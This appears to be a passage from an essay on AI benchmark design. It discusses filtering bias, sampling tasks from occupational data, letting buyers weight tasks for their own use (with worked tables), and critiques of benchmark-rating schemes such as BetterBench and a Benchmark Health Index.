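With a standard deviation of 10 points, a model similar to the filtering model (*r* = 0.9) gains less than one point, while a very different design (*r* = 0.5) gains four. A filter based on BERT therefore favours designs unlike BERT, whereas GLUE favoured Transformers. MMLU-Pro's filter relied heavily on Llama 2 models and slightly favoured models unlike them.

Organisers can reduce the bias from filtering by using several unrelated types of model, and by publishing the rejected tasks with their scores so that others can check the effect. They could also avoid filtering by replacing the test data regularly. Dehghani and colleagues cite TREC and WMT, yearly evaluations of search and translation, as examples. New data make it harder to tune a model to the test, but will not create room for improvement if models have already mastered the task.

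### Sampling from an outside description

Organisers could instead draw tasks from a description of the field of activity written without AI models in mind. This is meant to reduce the influence of habit and convenience, because the description includes activities that are awkward to test. The image benchmark VTAB similarly defines a model's score as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks that people can solve by sight.

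Wang and colleagues, who compared AI agent benchmarks with the US labour market, propose a measure of coverage. They arrange official data on occupations into a tree, from broad job families down to single occupations and their duties, and do the same for skills. A benchmark's coverage is the percentage of branches its tasks touch. Together, the 43 benchmarks they studied covered 56.5% of the work tree and 85.4% of the skills tree. They recommend that new benchmarks either aim for broad coverage or concentrate on neglected fields with plenty of computer work, such as law and management.

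Coverage is easy to achieve because one task is enough to cover a job family. A suite with 78 programming tasks and one task from each of the other 22 job families would cover every family, yet programming would still make up 78% of an average score. Organisers also need to decide how many tasks each family deserves. They could base this on the number of workers or on total pay, both of which Wang and colleagues calculate. Using pay instead of worker numbers would give more tasks to management and fewer to personal care, and the data cannot determine which measure is right.

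A task can also belong to the right occupation without resembling the job. Wang and colleagues found that 27% of the tasks they examined needed only one skill, whereas real work usually combines several. Tasks written by people tended to be more realistic than automatically generated ones, but cost more.

Occupational data cover paid work in one country as people do it today, so they leave out unpaid care and any new kind of work that AI might make possible. A benchmark for scientific discovery would need a different source. Still, organisers who sample this way have to name their source and weights, which critics can dispute much more easily than a set of tasks that simply came to mind.

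### Letting readers change the mix

Organisers can also publish the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. Dehghani and colleagues did this for 26 of the 31 possible selections from the Long Range Arena's five tasks. BigBird, the winner on the full suite, led on nine of the 26. The Sparse Transformer led on five, and the ordinary Transformer and the Performer on four each. Readers can see that BigBird was the best overall but far from a safe choice for any particular job.

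Eight tasks allow 255 selections and VTAB's 19 allow 524,287, so nobody can read a full list for a large suite. Counting wins also gives every selection equal weight, although most match nobody's needs. Letting readers weight the tasks for their own use is usually more helpful.

Suppose a suite of five tasks has tested three models, and a law firm and a software company are each choosing one. Each has estimated how much of its intended use falls under each task:

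| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Law firm | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 92 | 81 | 66 | 0% | 60% |
| Questions about documents | 70 | 79 | 91 | 50% | 10% |
| Summaries | 74 | 82 | 86 | 30% | 10% |
| Translation | 72 | 77 | 82 | 20% | 0% |
| Spreadsheets | 88 | 81 | 70 | 0% | 20% |

To get a model's score for the law firm, multiply each task score by the firm's weight and add the results. For model C, this is 0.5 × 91 + 0.3 × 86 + 0.2 × 82, or 87.7. The totals are:

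| Weights | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 79.2 | **80.0** | 79.0 |
| Law firm | 71.6 | 79.5 | **87.7** |
| Software company | **87.2** | 80.9 | 71.3 |

A leaderboard with equal weights would put B first, though neither buyer should choose it. For each buyer, the best model beats B by more than six points, but the three averages on the leaderboard are within a point of each other, so a reader could conclude that the choice hardly matters.

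Readers can also check how much an uncertain weight matters. If the law firm might start writing software, it can give coding a share of the weight and shrink the others in proportion. C stays ahead until coding reaches about 35% of the total, when B overtakes it. The firm can therefore choose C without an exact forecast, as long as it is reasonably confident that coding will stay below that share of its work.

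A vendor could look at the scores and then invent a use that its model wins, so buyers should choose their weights before they see any scores. Weighting tasks by time spent is not always right, because a rare mistake in a translated contract may do more harm than many poor summaries. No weighting can make up for a task that the suite lacks. If the law firm mainly wants help with negotiation, these five scores may be of little use to it.

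Readers also need separate scores for each task, with enough detail to know what they mean. The *Evaluation Cards* system, by Reuel and colleagues, traces each published score to the exact part of the benchmark and the metric that produced it. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one set of advanced problems, as run by one testing firm. In the system's records, 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. Because evaluators had largely ignored earlier documentation forms, the system collects most of its information automatically.

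### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

Some researchers rate benchmarks so that others can pick good ones. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, rated 24 benchmarks against a checklist of 46 good practices drawn from earlier research and interviews, such as involving subject experts in the test's design and reporting statistical uncertainty. At least two people scored each benchmark from 0 to 15 on every item. MMLU had the lowest average, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, scored 11.0. Developers had been reporting results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

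Popularity does not raise a benchmark's score on the checklist, and anyone can dispute an item. The checklist's makers admit that benchmark developers could raise their scores by meeting the easy items first, since all items count equally. A high score also doesn't show that a benchmark suits a particular use.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, relied on published scores instead of human ratings. They collected results for 158 benchmarks from the reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The index combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

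- Separation is high if a benchmark spreads models out and few pairs have nearly the same score.
- Headroom is high if strong models still score low on it.
- Adoption is high if many strong models have reported results on it.

| Benchmark | Separation | Headroom | Adoption | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1 |
| ZeroBench | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 7 |
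| AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 16 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 57 |
| MMLU | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 126 |

AIME 2025, a set of school math competition problems, ranks 16th even though models have little room left to improve on it, and adoption supplies 46% of its score. If an equally good benchmark had reported results from only as many strong models as ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles, its index would be about 0.35, which would put it below MMLU-Pro in 57th place. An index meant to help people choose benchmarks would therefore steer them away from this one because others had not chosen it yet, which is the same copying that lets a benchmark keep an early lead.

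When Zhu and colleagues rate a benchmark, they avoid one kind of circularity by judging each model's strength from its win rates on all the other benchmarks. But developers chose to report those benchmarks too. If most of them test programming and mathematics, models good at those subjects will count as strong, and the benchmarks their developers report will get extra credit.

*Benchmark²*, by Qian and colleagues, makes the circularity more direct by judging a benchmark partly on whether it ranks models as other benchmarks do. Suppose nine tests measure programming and a tenth measures negotiation. The tenth will probably agree least with the rest, so a rule that favours agreement would remove the only test of a different skill. A badly made test would also disagree with the others. To tell the two apart, researchers could split each test's questions in half at random and compare the rankings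 from the two halves. The rankings should be similar if the test measures a different skill, but not if its results are mostly noise.

Headroom can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI estimated that 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If a benchmark has that many broken tasks, honest scores cannot go much above 70%, and the index would count the remaining 30 points as room for progress. Someone still has to read the questions to find the broken ones.

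As a check, Zhu and colleagues compared the index scores of seven benchmarks widely regarded as worn out with those of five in active use at the frontier. The first group averaged 0.225 and the second 0.605. But they picked the second group partly because recent reports still included those tests, which is much the same thing that adoption measures. They describe the result as face validity, meaning that the index looks right, rather than proof that it is.

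Zhu and colleagues also say that automatic weighting helps to "eliminate subjective bias". Their formula sets the weights from the spread of the three measures and the correlations between them, giving 33% to separation, 36% to headroom and 32% to adoption. These weights are so close to equal that the formula hardly matters. The decision to count adoption matters much more, since leaving it out moved benchmarks by an average of 11 places in the ranking, and one of them by 66. But they publish the three measures separately, so a reader looking for good tests that others have overlooked can set the weight on adoption to zero.
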